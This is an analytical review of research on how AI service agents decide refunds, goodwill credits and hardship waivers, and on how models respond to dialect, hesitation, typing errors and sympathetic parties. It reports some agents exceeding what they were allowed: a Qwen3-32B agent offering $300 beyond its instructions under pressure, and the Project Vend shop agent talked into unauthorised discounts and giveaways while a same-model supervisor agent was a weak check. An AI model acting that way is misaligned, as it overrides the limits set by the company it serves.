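Many people would consider an agent unfair if it ignored fault completely. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 1989 that justice requires compensating people for disadvantages they could not have avoided, which gives the control criterion some support in moral theory. In practice, if a company forgives late fees regardless of the reason, some customers may stop trying to pay on time. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for software that helps to allocate humanitarian aid, argues more broadly that a rule written into code should reflect the judgement of many cultures instead of the preferences of whoever wrote it, and that a person should still make the judgement.

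Lukk is much more worried about models copying human judgements. The benchmark scores models on how closely they match those judgements, but Lukk treats the score as a description, not a goal, and objects to models punishing people whose need has a stigmatised cause. The tenant who crashed while driving drunk faces the same eviction as the one who crashed on ice. Refusing her aid may also hurt children or others who had no part in the accident.

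The CARIN criteria call for caution because they describe how people judge, including tendencies that most people would not want an agent to copy. The identity criterion includes favouring members of one's own group, which auditors rightly count as bias. The attitude criterion includes rewarding gratitude. An agent that gave a customer a larger refund for thanking it more warmly would show persuasiveness bias, because her warmth does not make her more deserving.

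People also disagree about fault. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers interviewed people about kidney allocation. Some wanted to hold patients accountable for past drinking or smoking. Others thought these choices were in the past, or wanted to know whether the patient had sought treatment. A model that follows the majority would override the views of those who disagree.

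A company can reasonably decide that fault should count, but it needs a way to establish it. A bank can see from its own records that it caused a missed payment by blocking a customer's account, and can treat that customer differently from one who forgot to pay. When the agent has only the claimant's word, a rule against helping people at fault mostly excludes those who admit being at fault.

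## AI service agents deciding refunds and discounts

The models in Priest's and Lukk's tests read each claim once and returned a remedy, a rating or a sum of money. A service agent talks with the customer before it issues or refuses a refund. It looks up the order, answers objections and may ask questions. This gives a forceful customer several chances to press her case, but it also lets the agent ask a quiet customer for facts she left out.

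Two sets of simulated conversations from 2026 and a small shop in an AI company's office resemble cases where AI agents decide on hardship exceptions. Most of the customers want to return something, complain about bad service or get a bargain, and few plead hardship. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents use discretion under pressure than of how they respond to need.

### Returns with several defensible outcomes

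Amazon's returns policy accepts most products within 30 days if they are in original or unused condition, but does not define that condition. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) presents 40 return requests built around gaps like this. In one, a customer wants to return headphones tried for about two hours, a wall adapter used once and an unopened laptop cover. Amazon has already warned this customer about returning too much. An agent could refund all three items, refund only the cover, refuse, or hand the case to a person, and could justify any of these choices under the policy. For ten of the requests, three people marked the outcomes that an agent might plausibly choose. They found an average of 4.1 outcomes per request and disagreed about at least one in nine of the ten requests.

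GPT-4o-mini then played ten customers making each request. Each customer had a written description, or persona, covering age, job, income, shopping history and style of speech. Each persona also included scores from 1 to 5 on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and moodiness). The purchase and the defensible outcomes did not change with the customer, so the design resembles a matched-guise test held as a conversation.

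Each of four models served as the agent, for a total of 40 × 10 × 4 = 1,600 conversations. Of these, 34% ended in a full refund, 18% in a denial, 16% in a transfer to a human and 13% in a partial refund. In most of the rest, the customer gave up or got a replacement.

### Anxious, outgoing and agreeable customers

To see which customers came off better, Borkakoty and colleagues calculated

balance = customer goal score − company interest score

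for each conversation. Another model, GPT-5.4, acted as judge. It listed the customer's goals, checked how many of them the agent had met, and separately rated how well the agent had protected the company's interests. A higher balance means that the conversation went more the customer's way.

The balance rose with neuroticism (a rank correlation of 0.109) and extraversion (0.077), and fell with agreeableness (−0.054). Openness and conscientiousness made no significant difference. Rank correlations run from −1 to 1, so these are all small. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the more neurotic of two customers has the better balance about 54% of the time, and the less agreeable of two customers has the better balance about 52% of the time.

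Borkakoty and colleagues conclude that agents currently appear to reward extraverted, neurotic and less agreeable customers. The evidence is weaker than the total of 1,600 conversations might suggest, because there were only ten customer personas, each used in 160 conversations. The reported significance levels are roughly what one would get by treating every conversation as independent. The personas also differed in more than personality. The one that the researchers describe at length is a policy analyst who earns $85,000 to $110,000, placed 25 orders in the past year and scores 5 for both openness and agreeableness. Ten personas are too few to show which of these traits mattered. If the most neurotic persona also happened to have a spotless shopping history, for example, all 160 of its conversations might go well for that reason, and the analysis would attribute the result to neuroticism.

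Customers' conduct could also produce the pattern without any bias in the agent. An agreeable customer may accept a partial refund that an anxious one would dispute, so the anxious customer would end up with more even if the agent made both the same first offer. Customers with the same claim would still receive unequal refunds, but the difference would come from bargaining, not from how they described the problem.

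The balance is also GPT-5.4's rating of whose interests the agent served, not a count of refunds. When two other judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Mistral model, rescored 320 of the conversations, their ratings correlated with GPT-5.4's at only 0.42 and 0.35. When GPT-5.4 classified the agent's decision as one of seven outcomes in a test set of 25 conversations, it agreed with human annotators only 56% of the time. Random mistakes would mostly make a real difference between customers harder to detect, but mistakes that depend on tone could create a false one, for instance if the judge took a gracious refusal to a polite customer for a partial success.

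Comparing actual decisions is more direct. Borkakoty and colleagues did this for gender and found nearly identical denial rates, 17.6% for female personas and 17.4% for male ones.

### The agent's instructions and its inconsistency

The manner the company assigned to the agent affected denials more clearly than the customer's personality did. Borkakoty and colleagues tested five manners, from "direct" to "very helpful". In all four models, direct agents denied the most requests and very helpful agents the fewest. The association between manner and denial was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), and it was statistically significant in each model.

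Some of this is just the agents following their instructions. The direct agent is instructed to decide strictly by the policy, while the very helpful agent is allowed to bend small rules and approve borderline cases. But a company could easily write such a description to set the tone of its customer service and unintentionally change its refund policy too. Instead of denying requests, some models refunded more, and others passed more cases to a human.

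Chance affected the outcomes as well. The researchers ran 98 of the scenarios three times with the same model and the same customer persona, and counted how often two runs ended the same way:

| Agent | Runs with the same outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed with each other on 21.1% of the scenarios. Two outcomes drawn at random from all 1,600 conversations would match about 20% of the time, so one model's decision was little help in predicting the other's.

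These figures overstate how unpredictable the agents were, because the simulated customer also behaved differently from run to run and some of the outcome labels overlap. In a smaller version of the test with airline complaints, GPT-5's outcome varied across identical runs in 46 of 100 scenarios, but in only 23 after the researchers merged labels that meant nearly the same thing. Even so, two customers with the same claim and the same personality often received different treatment, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from comparing one moving conversation with one plain conversation.

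When Borkakoty and colleagues added a definite interpretation of each ambiguous clause, the judge's rating of how well the agents followed policy rose slightly, by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. The experiment did not test whether clearer rules also narrowed the differences between personas.

### Compensation before the facts are known

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses ServiceBench, a set of 2,500 cases the researchers reconstructed from public complaints about bad service. Customers had posted the complaints on the social network X to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery companies. In each case, the simulated customer knows everything that happened to her but reveals it gradually. The agent starts with the company's record, a short summary and her opening message.

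The agent can offer a refund, compensation or goodwill. A refund returns some or all of the price, and compensation covers a loss. The agent may promise either only if the company's record supports it. Goodwill is a voucher or credit of up to $200, given as an apology when the company was at fault or the problem seriously affected the customer. It is the closest of the three to a hardship exception because it depends most on the agent's discretion. The goodwill measure was the highest amount the agent offered in a conversation, or zero if it offered none.

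Agents often offered goodwill almost immediately. To find out how much they knew by then, Ng and colleagues divided each customer's experience into separate facts and calculated

information coverage = facts disclosed before the first offer / all relevant facts

The table shows when each agent made its first offer and the average coverage at that point.

| Agent | First reply | Second reply | Later | No offer | Information coverage |
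|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 48% | 9% | 12% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 17% | 8% | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 5% | 1% | 2% | 19% |

Ng and colleagues think the agents use early offers as an easy way to close a complaint without dealing with it. An agent that makes an early offer sets the amount using only a fifth to a quarter of the facts, mainly those the customer happened to mention first. Early offers therefore may not help plain-spoken customers, even though they get a credit without having to tell a long story.

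When the researchers gave agents the customer's whole experience at the start, the agents handled the complaints better and offered moderately more goodwill compensation. A customer who sets everything out in her first message therefore probably does better than one who waits for questions, because of the facts she provides rather than how she presents them.

The offers rose only moderately with the seriousness of the complaint. GPT-5 offered an average of about $42 for the least serious categories, $54 for the middle group and $60 for the most serious. The offers varied more between models. For hotel complaints, Llama 3.3 70B offered an average of $19.50 and Qwen3-32B offered $90.60.

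The customer's behaviour could also change the amount. GPT-5 normally played the customers, but for one comparison Ng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead. With the new customers, GPT-5's average offer as the agent fell from $52.90 to $36.00. Its average had never dropped below $49.40 in five runs with the original customers, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall of about $17 is nearly as large as the difference between GPT-5's offers for the least and most serious complaints. However, the other six agents' averages changed by about $4 or less. The two sets of customers may also have disclosed different facts or pressed for different lengths of time.

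### Passive and aggressive customers

Ng and colleagues also gave the customers four communication styles by combining assertive or passive with warm or cold. An assertive, cold customer states the problem and the outcome she expects, rejects vague explanations and demands accountability. A passive, warm customer is patient and polite, and responds to a poor offer with gentle concern. A passive, cold customer gives short replies and few details unless the agent asks specific questions.

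The agents often only reacted to passive customers instead of taking the lead, while highly aggressive customers could push them into conceding too much. Both mistakes favour forceful customers, as one would expect from agents with persuasiveness bias. But concessions can include extra apologies and promises as well as extra money.

The styles also affected what the simulated customers said, not just how they said it. Passive and cold customers were instructed to give limited details, and assertive ones to say what outcome they wanted. The agent therefore received different facts and requests even when the customer's experience was the same. People who had worked in service industries for at least two years rated the simulated customers' realism 4.12 out of 5 on average, although real customers with their own money at stake may push harder or give up sooner.

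One conversation, with Qwen3-32B as the agent, shows how pressure can raise an offer even when the customer adds hardly any new facts after her first message. An airline customer had paid $399 for a lounge membership that turned out not to cover her trip, and she said the limits had not been clear when she bought it. The agent offered her a $50 credit in its first reply. When she objected that this was nowhere near what she had paid, the agent raised its offer to $200. When she mentioned disputing the charge through her bank, it offered $300, more than its instructions allowed. She then asked for the full $399, and the agent cut its offer back to $200.

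In another conversation, a 71-year-old wheelchair user told DeepSeek-V4-Pro that a driver had refused to help load his chair and had complained during the ride about the extra time. The agent offered a $50 credit in its second reply and never raised it or refunded the fare, although he threatened to go to regulators and publicise what had happened. A customer misled about a purchase was therefore offered up to six times as much as a passenger who had suffered discrimination. Different models handled the two complaints, and Ng and colleagues chose both to illustrate failures, so the cases do not show how often insistence leads to a better offer.

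Agents can learn to offer less and handle complaints better. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,125 examples of good replies and then on 1,018 pairs of better and worse ones. The average goodwill amount it offered fell from about $86 to $45, while its overall rating rose from 2.95 to 3.58 out of 5. A lower average does not by itself make an agent fairer, because the agent could save money by refusing only the customers who do not insist.

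### Discounts in Anthropic's office shop

The customers in both benchmarks were language models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an agent that dealt with real people and real goods. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and discussed orders with employees over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit.

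Employees talked the agent, called Claudius, into issuing many discount codes. Many other people then used those discounts to lower their own quoted prices. Claudius also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned whether a 25% staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers worked for Anthropic. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suggested that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

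A second report with the same main title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a longer trial with newer models, better tools and a supervisor. The supervisor was another AI agent, Seymour Cash, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. After it arrived, there were about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But there were three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits, each of which gave up all the revenue from a sale.

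Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. That approval rate, about 89%, covers only the requests Claudius chose to pass on, so it doesn't show how many customers got what they wanted. Cash was still a weak check on Claudius. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses. A company that has one model review another's hardship exceptions may have the same problem if both respond to the same kinds of appeal.

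Claudius also accepted claims without evidence. It believed an employee who said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the supervisor. A customer who tells an agent that she has lost her job is also asking to be believed without evidence, usually with much better reason.

The shop provides only anecdotal evidence, because its customers were colleagues who enjoyed testing the agent and nobody randomly assigned them to ask in different ways. Anthropic credited better instructions with reducing unwise discounts, but also observed that employees had grown tired of pressing for deals, so it is hard to tell how much the agent itself improved. Anthropic's reports show that asking worked, which would give an advantage to employees who felt comfortable asking an AI for a favour, but they do not compare persuasive requests with plain ones.

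### Hardship claims in debt negotiations

People who owe money often explain that they are ill, out of work or supporting children, and a collector can reduce the debt or spread out the payments. Researchers have begun to test language models in these negotiations, which involve need more directly than disputes over purchases such as headphones.

In *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), simulated debtors negotiate over how much of the debt the collector will cancel and how many months they have to pay the rest. The collector may also try to get part of the money, usually 25% to 50%, within 14 days. Debtors are advised to explain their income and expenses, including burdens such as medical bills or a child's education, but they can reveal or withhold this information depending on how it might affect the negotiation. This is realistic, but it means that what debtors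 say can vary along with how they say it.

*Everyone is unique* (2026) criticises earlier work for modelling debtors' finances but overlooking their behaviour. Its benchmark, DebtBench, adds personas and draws on real conversations between collectors and debtors from a financial technology company. Most existing models succeeded in fewer than 75% of the negotiations. The researchers also trained their own model, DebtGPT, to adapt to each debtor while pursuing long-term repayment and a good experience for them.

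Adapting to the person can be harmless or unfair, depending on what the agent adapts. A frightened debtor may need a gentler explanation than an angry one, and an agent that gives it treats both well. But if the angry debtor gets a larger reduction despite having the same income and bills, the agent is rewarding her anger. A model trained to recover as much debt as possible could learn to do this without being told to, because it would recover more by making larger concessions to people who would otherwise refuse to pay and smaller ones to people who would pay anyway.

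No published experiment seems to have compared how often an AI agent waives a charge when the same hardship is described plainly and when it is described emotionally. One may exist, since the field is new, but neither customer service benchmark can substitute for it, because Borkakoty and colleagues' personas and Ng and colleagues' communication styles both changed how customers bargained as well as how they spoke.

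Such an experiment would not be hard to design. It would be a matched-guise test with a plain and an emotional opening message, and the customer's answers to any follow-up questions would be fixed in advance. The agent would have a tool for waiving the fee, so that the experimenter could count decisions without relying on a judge's ratings. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version would need roughly

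n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

independent conversations, where p is the average share of requests granted and d is the difference to detect. An agent that grants about half of its requests would need around 180 conversations per version to reveal a 15-point difference, but 1,600 to reveal a 5-point one. These would have to cover many different hardships, since repeating a single story 1,600 times would show only how the agent responds to that story. Running the same conversations with and without follow-up questions would also show which claimants the questions help.

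## Dialect, hesitation and typing errors in messages to language models

A claimant can give an agent every relevant fact and still be refused because of how she writes. Suppose her message is "i think i lost my job so maybe the fee could be waved?" An agent that refuses her may have misread "waved" and misunderstood the request. It may have inferred that she is uneducated or foreign, and judged her by what it associates with such people. Or it may have taken "maybe" as a sign that she can manage without the money. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Correcting the spelling, for example, would prevent the misreading but leave "maybe" in place.

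Researchers in medicine, hiring, housing and criminal justice have tested language models with messages written in unfamiliar or hesitant language. The medical tests are closest to hardship requests, because patients describe their own problems and the model advises how much help they should get.

### Patients who mistype, hesitate or exclaim

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) used 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a short medical record, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each message in nine ways that were meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. In one message, a woman with melanoma asks whether a rash is a side effect of her treatment. The uncertain version begins "I think I've developed a rash" and ends "I'm not sure". The dramatic version, which the researchers call "colorful", begins "Oh god".

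Four models answered the messages in the role of a doctor: GPT-4, a large and a small version of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, which is built for medicine. The small Llama model then read each answer and recorded whether it advised the patient to manage at home, to come in for a visit, or to have a test or other medical resource. To allow for random variation in the models' answers, Gourabathina and colleagues measured

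extra changes = share of decisions that change after the alteration − share that change when the model answers the original again

The table gives the results for the question of managing at home, in percentage points.

| Alteration | What it does | Extra changes in either direction | Extra changes towards home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | Adds exclamations and words such as "wow" and "really" | 12.9 | 6.5 |
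| Uncertain language | Adds words such as "maybe", "sort of" and "think" | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | Makes a male patient female, or the reverse | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | Takes out words that show the patient's gender | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | Inserts or replaces letters at 3% of positions | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Exclamation marks | Replaces the full stops | 6.8 | 3.5 |
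| Extra spaces | Inserts spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Lower case | Removes all capitals | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Upper case | Puts everything in capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 |

All nine alterations made the advice less stable. Gourabathina and colleagues also report that advice to manage at home increased by about 5 points. They give the average as 4.55, but the nine figures in the last column of their table average 3.8.

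It is doubtful that the models became less generous overall, because the last column leaves out patients whose advice changed the other way. Dramatic language produced 12.9 points of extra changes, including 6.5 towards home care. If both figures are shares of all messages, the other 6.4 points were away from home care and almost cancel these out. For uncertain language, changes away from home care outnumbered changes towards it by more than two to one. If the last column covers only patients whom the model had first told to seek care, changes towards home care make up even less of the total. The group gap could therefore be close to zero for several alterations, even though advice to individual patients clearly became less stable. Lower case is the main exception, since nearly all of its extra changes were towards home care.

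The models' overall accuracy, judged against doctors' answers, also stayed about the same. Gourabathina and colleagues write that they wanted to show that responses change, not that any particular change will reliably occur. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home, but that figure counts changes in both directions.

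Unstable advice can still do harm, because an unnecessary appointment for one patient doesn't make up for another's missed emergency. Judged against the doctors' answers, the models wrongly recommended home care for about 4 more patients in 100 when the messages were altered. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for female patients than for male ones.

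Asking patients questions did not reduce these effects. In a separate test, the models had to name the disease in 1,333 written cases. Seven of the alterations reduced accuracy by an average of 7.5 points when the models read the whole case, and by 7.6 points when they questioned a simulated patient over several turns. This test did not include the uncertain and dramatic versions, so it doesn't show whether follow-up questions help patients who hesitate.

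### How medical students reacted

A follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared the same kinds of models with 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. Three students read each text and answered yes or no to the same questions about home care, visits and resources. No student saw two versions of one case. The students recommended home care more often than the models did, by roughly 37 percentage points.

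The researchers conclude that changes of gender and style affect models more than people. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on both studies, told MIT News that models are "fragile to changes that human clinicians are not". The evidence is a statistic called mutual information, which measures how well the decision on the original message predicts the decision on the altered one:

MI = Σ P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

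Here a is the decision on the original, b is the decision on the altered version, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. The students scored higher, which the researchers take to mean that the students' decisions were more stable.

But mutual information is a poor measure of stability when one side nearly always gives the same answer. A model that recommended home care for 2% of patients and never changed a recommendation would score 0.10. A group of students that recommended home care for 40% of patients both before and after the alteration, but changed its decision on one patient in five, would score 0.18. The students would look more stable, although only they changed any decisions. The real models recommended home care at rates near zero, so the comparison favours the students.

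Other figures from the same study suggest that the students reacted strongly to dramatic language. The majority of students agreed with the majority of models about home care in 38% of cases on the original cancer questions and 94% on the dramatic versions. Three of the four models hardly ever recommended home care to cancer patients, so most of this rise probably came from students who stopped recommending it once patients sounded alarmed. If so, the students treated drama as a sign of need. The study is therefore weak evidence that people ignore style.

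### African American English and the first dialect audits

In the patient studies, the writer's social background mostly had to be guessed. Dialect signals it more clearly. Audits of how language models respond to dialect began with *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which adapted the matched-guise test, developed in Montreal, to written English. An earlier version, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, describes the method and results in detail.

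The researchers mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and their translations into standard American English. One writer says of bad dreams that "they be feelin too real", which becomes "they feel too real". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because speakers of different dialects often talk about different things. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4.

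The dialect prompts did not mention race. GPT-4 most strongly associated the dialect with the words "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When prompts named Black people explicitly, its top words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". An auditor who tested only the named group would have seen these favorable associations and missed the unfavorable ones. Training on human feedback improved models' associations with the named group but did not clearly change their associations with the dialect.

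Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to decide imaginary trials for an unspecified crime, with a tweet by the defendant as the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. For GPT-4 the rates were 49.8% and 35.3%. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of the dialect and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. The models also tended to match speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

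These gaps are much wider than the half-point differences between education and status styles that Priest found in bank complaints. One likely reason is that a tweet about bad dreams has no bearing on guilt, so the models could judge only by the writing. A hardship claim gives the agent at least some relevant facts, which should reduce the effect of dialect. But a one-line request with no evidence resembles the tweet more than a detailed complaint does.

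### Dialects of German and Nigerian English

The models in the *Nature* study are now old, but *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers had not fixed the problem by 2025. The study covers ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The researchers took 350 Wikipedia passages in seven regional varieties, such as Bavarian and Low German, and had GPT-4o translate them into standard German. A native speaker corrected the translations. Each model then saw a passage by "Writer A" and the matching passage by "Writer B", wrote a short profile of each person and decided, for example, which of them should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker.

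Bui and colleagues scored each decision +1 if it followed the stereotype and −1 if it went against it. In decisions about education, GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.91, meaning it followed the stereotype about 95 times in 100. Larger models showed more bias than smaller ones from the same family, as Hofmann and colleagues had also found. A company should not expect this kind of bias to shrink when it moves its agent to a larger model.

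The score exaggerates what would happen to a single claimant. The models had to give one job to each writer, so they could not treat the two alike, and the passages showed nothing about the writers except how they wrote. In Lukk's test of aid requests, models could divide money equally and usually did when only the names differed. Also, few Germans would write to a bank in the full dialect of a Bavarian Wikipedia article. Bui and colleagues note that the dialects are mainly spoken, but they influence informal writing such as chat messages, and many customers contact agents by chat.

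In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the method to housing, comparing standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias along two dimensions, the racial identity that a variety suggests and its prestige. Prestige matters for service agents because it can disadvantage people within a group as well as between groups. For example, an agent could treat a Nigerian customer who writes in Pidgin differently from one who writes in the standard variety. Both this audit and the one in *Nature* mostly measured probabilities inside the model, and small shifts in these may not change a customer's outcome.

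People who learned English as adults are probably the largest group this bias could affect, but there is little evidence about them. Gourabathina and colleagues used typing errors and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English. This is a poor substitute, because learners' mistakes are usually dropped articles, wrong tenses or idioms translated literally, which can reveal where someone comes from in a way that typing errors cannot. An audit would need messages from real second-language writers, paired with versions that correct the language without changing any facts.

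### Misreading, group stereotypes and hesitation

Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting text in African American English but associated it more strongly with negative stereotypes. This suggests that misreading did not cause the dialect results. If it had, models that understood the dialect better should have judged its speakers less harshly.

Bui and colleagues tested misreading more directly by garbling standard German. They altered each word with a probability of 50%, by changing a letter or by inserting, deleting or replacing a word. For every trait except friendliness, the larger models showed more bias against the dialects than against the garbled text. The control is imperfect because a model may find garbled German easier to follow than North Frisian, which linguists usually class as a separate language. But the researchers also ran a version with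 no dialect text, only a statement that one person "writes in standard German" and the other in a dialect. The models then had no dialect to misread, and the bias was usually stronger. Of the three mechanisms, only a stereotype about the group explains this result.

The *Nature* audit tested how models judge a person, but an agent also has to extract dates, amounts and a request from the message, so misreading can still matter. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) concerns models that change the dialect into standard English without being asked. An agent that did this while summarising a claim could alter its meaning. For example, "he be working" in African American English means that he works regularly, not that he is working now, and the difference could matter when someone describes an unsteady income.

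The patient studies are less helpful for separating the mechanisms. Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice about as often as typing errors did, even though it leaves nothing to misread. Capital letters also changed the advice, and they suggest no obvious social group. The simplest explanation is that the models are sensitive to almost any alteration, as Priest found with paraphrases of bank complaints. After removing the signs of gender, Gourabathina and colleagues found that advice differed between patients the models guessed to be male and those they guessed to be female. However, the illness could have influenced both the guess and the advice. GPT-4 recommended urgent action to none of the cancer patients it guessed to be female, which may only mean that it associates some urgent conditions with men.

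Hesitation has a clearer effect on how models judge ability. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified*, 2025) wrote confident and hedged answers to 100 job interview questions, with the same content in each pair. Seven models marked them on a five-point scale. Hedged answers averaged 2.61, about 20% lower than the 3.28 for confident ones. (The abstract's figure of 25.6% is roughly how much higher the confident answers scored.) All seven models scored the confident answers higher and rejected hedging candidates more often. The result resembles the one for powerless speech in the Duke courtroom experiments.

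Hedging could also create a gap between men and women, though probably a small one. One study that Kharchenko and colleagues cite counted 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words from female interviewees and 20.3 from male interviewees, so the penalty for hedging would fall mostly on hesitant people of either sex.

Confident wording can also lead a model to accept a false claim. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's medical accuracy fell when a prompt stated someone else's opinion assertively, and recommends that users hedge. Someone who states a hardship firmly may benefit from the same weakness.

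But ability and belief are different from need. An interviewer wants to know whether a candidate understands the subject, and "I think" may suggest that she doesn't. The uncertain version of the patient messages is the closest test of whether models treat hesitancy as a sign of lesser need, and the extra changes there were mostly towards more care. So there is good evidence that models stereotype dialect speakers and mark down hesitant answers, but hardly any that they judge hesitant people to need less.

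An experiment on fee waivers could separate the mechanisms by changing one thing at a time:

- To test for misreading, give the agent an accurate list of the facts along with the original message. A gap that disappears was probably due to misreading.
- To test for stereotypes, leave a standard message unchanged but add a note that the customer usually writes in dialect.
- To test for hesitation, compare "I think I lost my job" with "maybe you could waive the fee". The first casts doubt on a fact, while the second only softens the request.

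### Medical advice and fee waivers

Gourabathina and colleagues could call some changes errors because they had doctors' answers for 80% of the cancer questions and 60% of the Reddit ones. If the doctors would have seen a patient whom the model sent home, an auditor knows the model was wrong. Fee waivers often have no such reference answer, so an auditor can show that an agent treated two equally needy customers differently, but not which decision was right. Medical judgments can also be an unreliable standard. In the MedPerturb study, agreement among medical students was only 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

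The lack of a standard also makes it harder to predict how decisions will change. In the follow-up, models rarely recommended home care, presumably because advising a visit seems safer. An agent handling late fees has no equally obvious safe answer. When a garbled message leaves it unsure, an agent whose instructions stress company revenue may refuse to waive the fee, while one with generous instructions may agree. The medical results show that small changes in typing can alter a decision, but a company can't use them to predict whether its own agent will become stricter or more lenient.

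Claimants also have more to gain by lying than patients, who seldom benefit from inventing a symptom. A medical model therefore has little reason to treat "I'm not sure" as evasive, but an agent watching for fraud could penalise hesitation more heavily. It could also distrust polished writing. None of these experiments gave the model a reason to suspect the writer of lying.

One finding about people applies more directly to hardship requests, because companies often let an AI agent summarise a conversation before a human supervisor decides. Gourabathina and colleagues had GPT-4 question a simulated patient and then summarise the replies. Medical students who read the summaries recommended home care over 30% more often than those who read the original cases, and they allocated about 20% fewer resources. The researchers suggest that the AI text may have left out or played down important details.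 A supervisor who reads "customer reports job loss, requests waiver" could likewise miss how serious the hardship is, which would most hurt claimants who mentioned it only hesitantly.

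## Sympathetic parties before an AI judge

A moving account of a job loss affects a clerk largely by making him feel sorry for the claimant. A decision-maker that did not respond to sympathy would be less easily persuaded by such an account, although spelling or dialect could still influence it. The best evidence that a language model can be unresponsive to sympathy comes from experiments in which models act as judges. Most of these experiments vary how sympathetic a party is, not how well he pleads, so they concern content more than delivery.

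### One appeal decided by judges, students and GPT-4o

Judges' oaths require them to put aside their feelings about the parties, as Rachlinski (2015) notes in *Heart Versus Head*. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested whether they do by giving US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers altered a real case to make four versions, and each judge saw one. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, for reasons with no legal bearing on the appeal, and a weak precedent (an earlier ruling on the same issue) either supported the lower court's decision or did not.

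Judges upheld the lower court's decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Only 31 judges took part. If about half saw each defendant, the margin of error on the 45-point difference is roughly 30 points either way.

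Spamann and Klöhn (2024) report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* that the same materials produced the opposite result with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students followed the precedent rather than their sympathies.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. As with the students, precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not.

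Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o act more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The first version of *Judge AI* reports "little success" with these prompts, and the revised abstract reports none.

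This is good evidence that sympathy can influence a model less than it influences experienced judges, but it comes from a single appeal. GPT-4o also followed precedent so consistently that nothing else about the case could change its decision much. The result therefore doesn't show how it would treat the same two defendants without a precedent to follow.

### Rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle a case once the facts are known, from standards, which leave the decision-maker to weigh the facts. "Waive one late fee a year" is a rule, and "waive the fee in cases of genuine hardship" is a standard. Sympathy probably has more influence under a standard because several outcomes are defensible.

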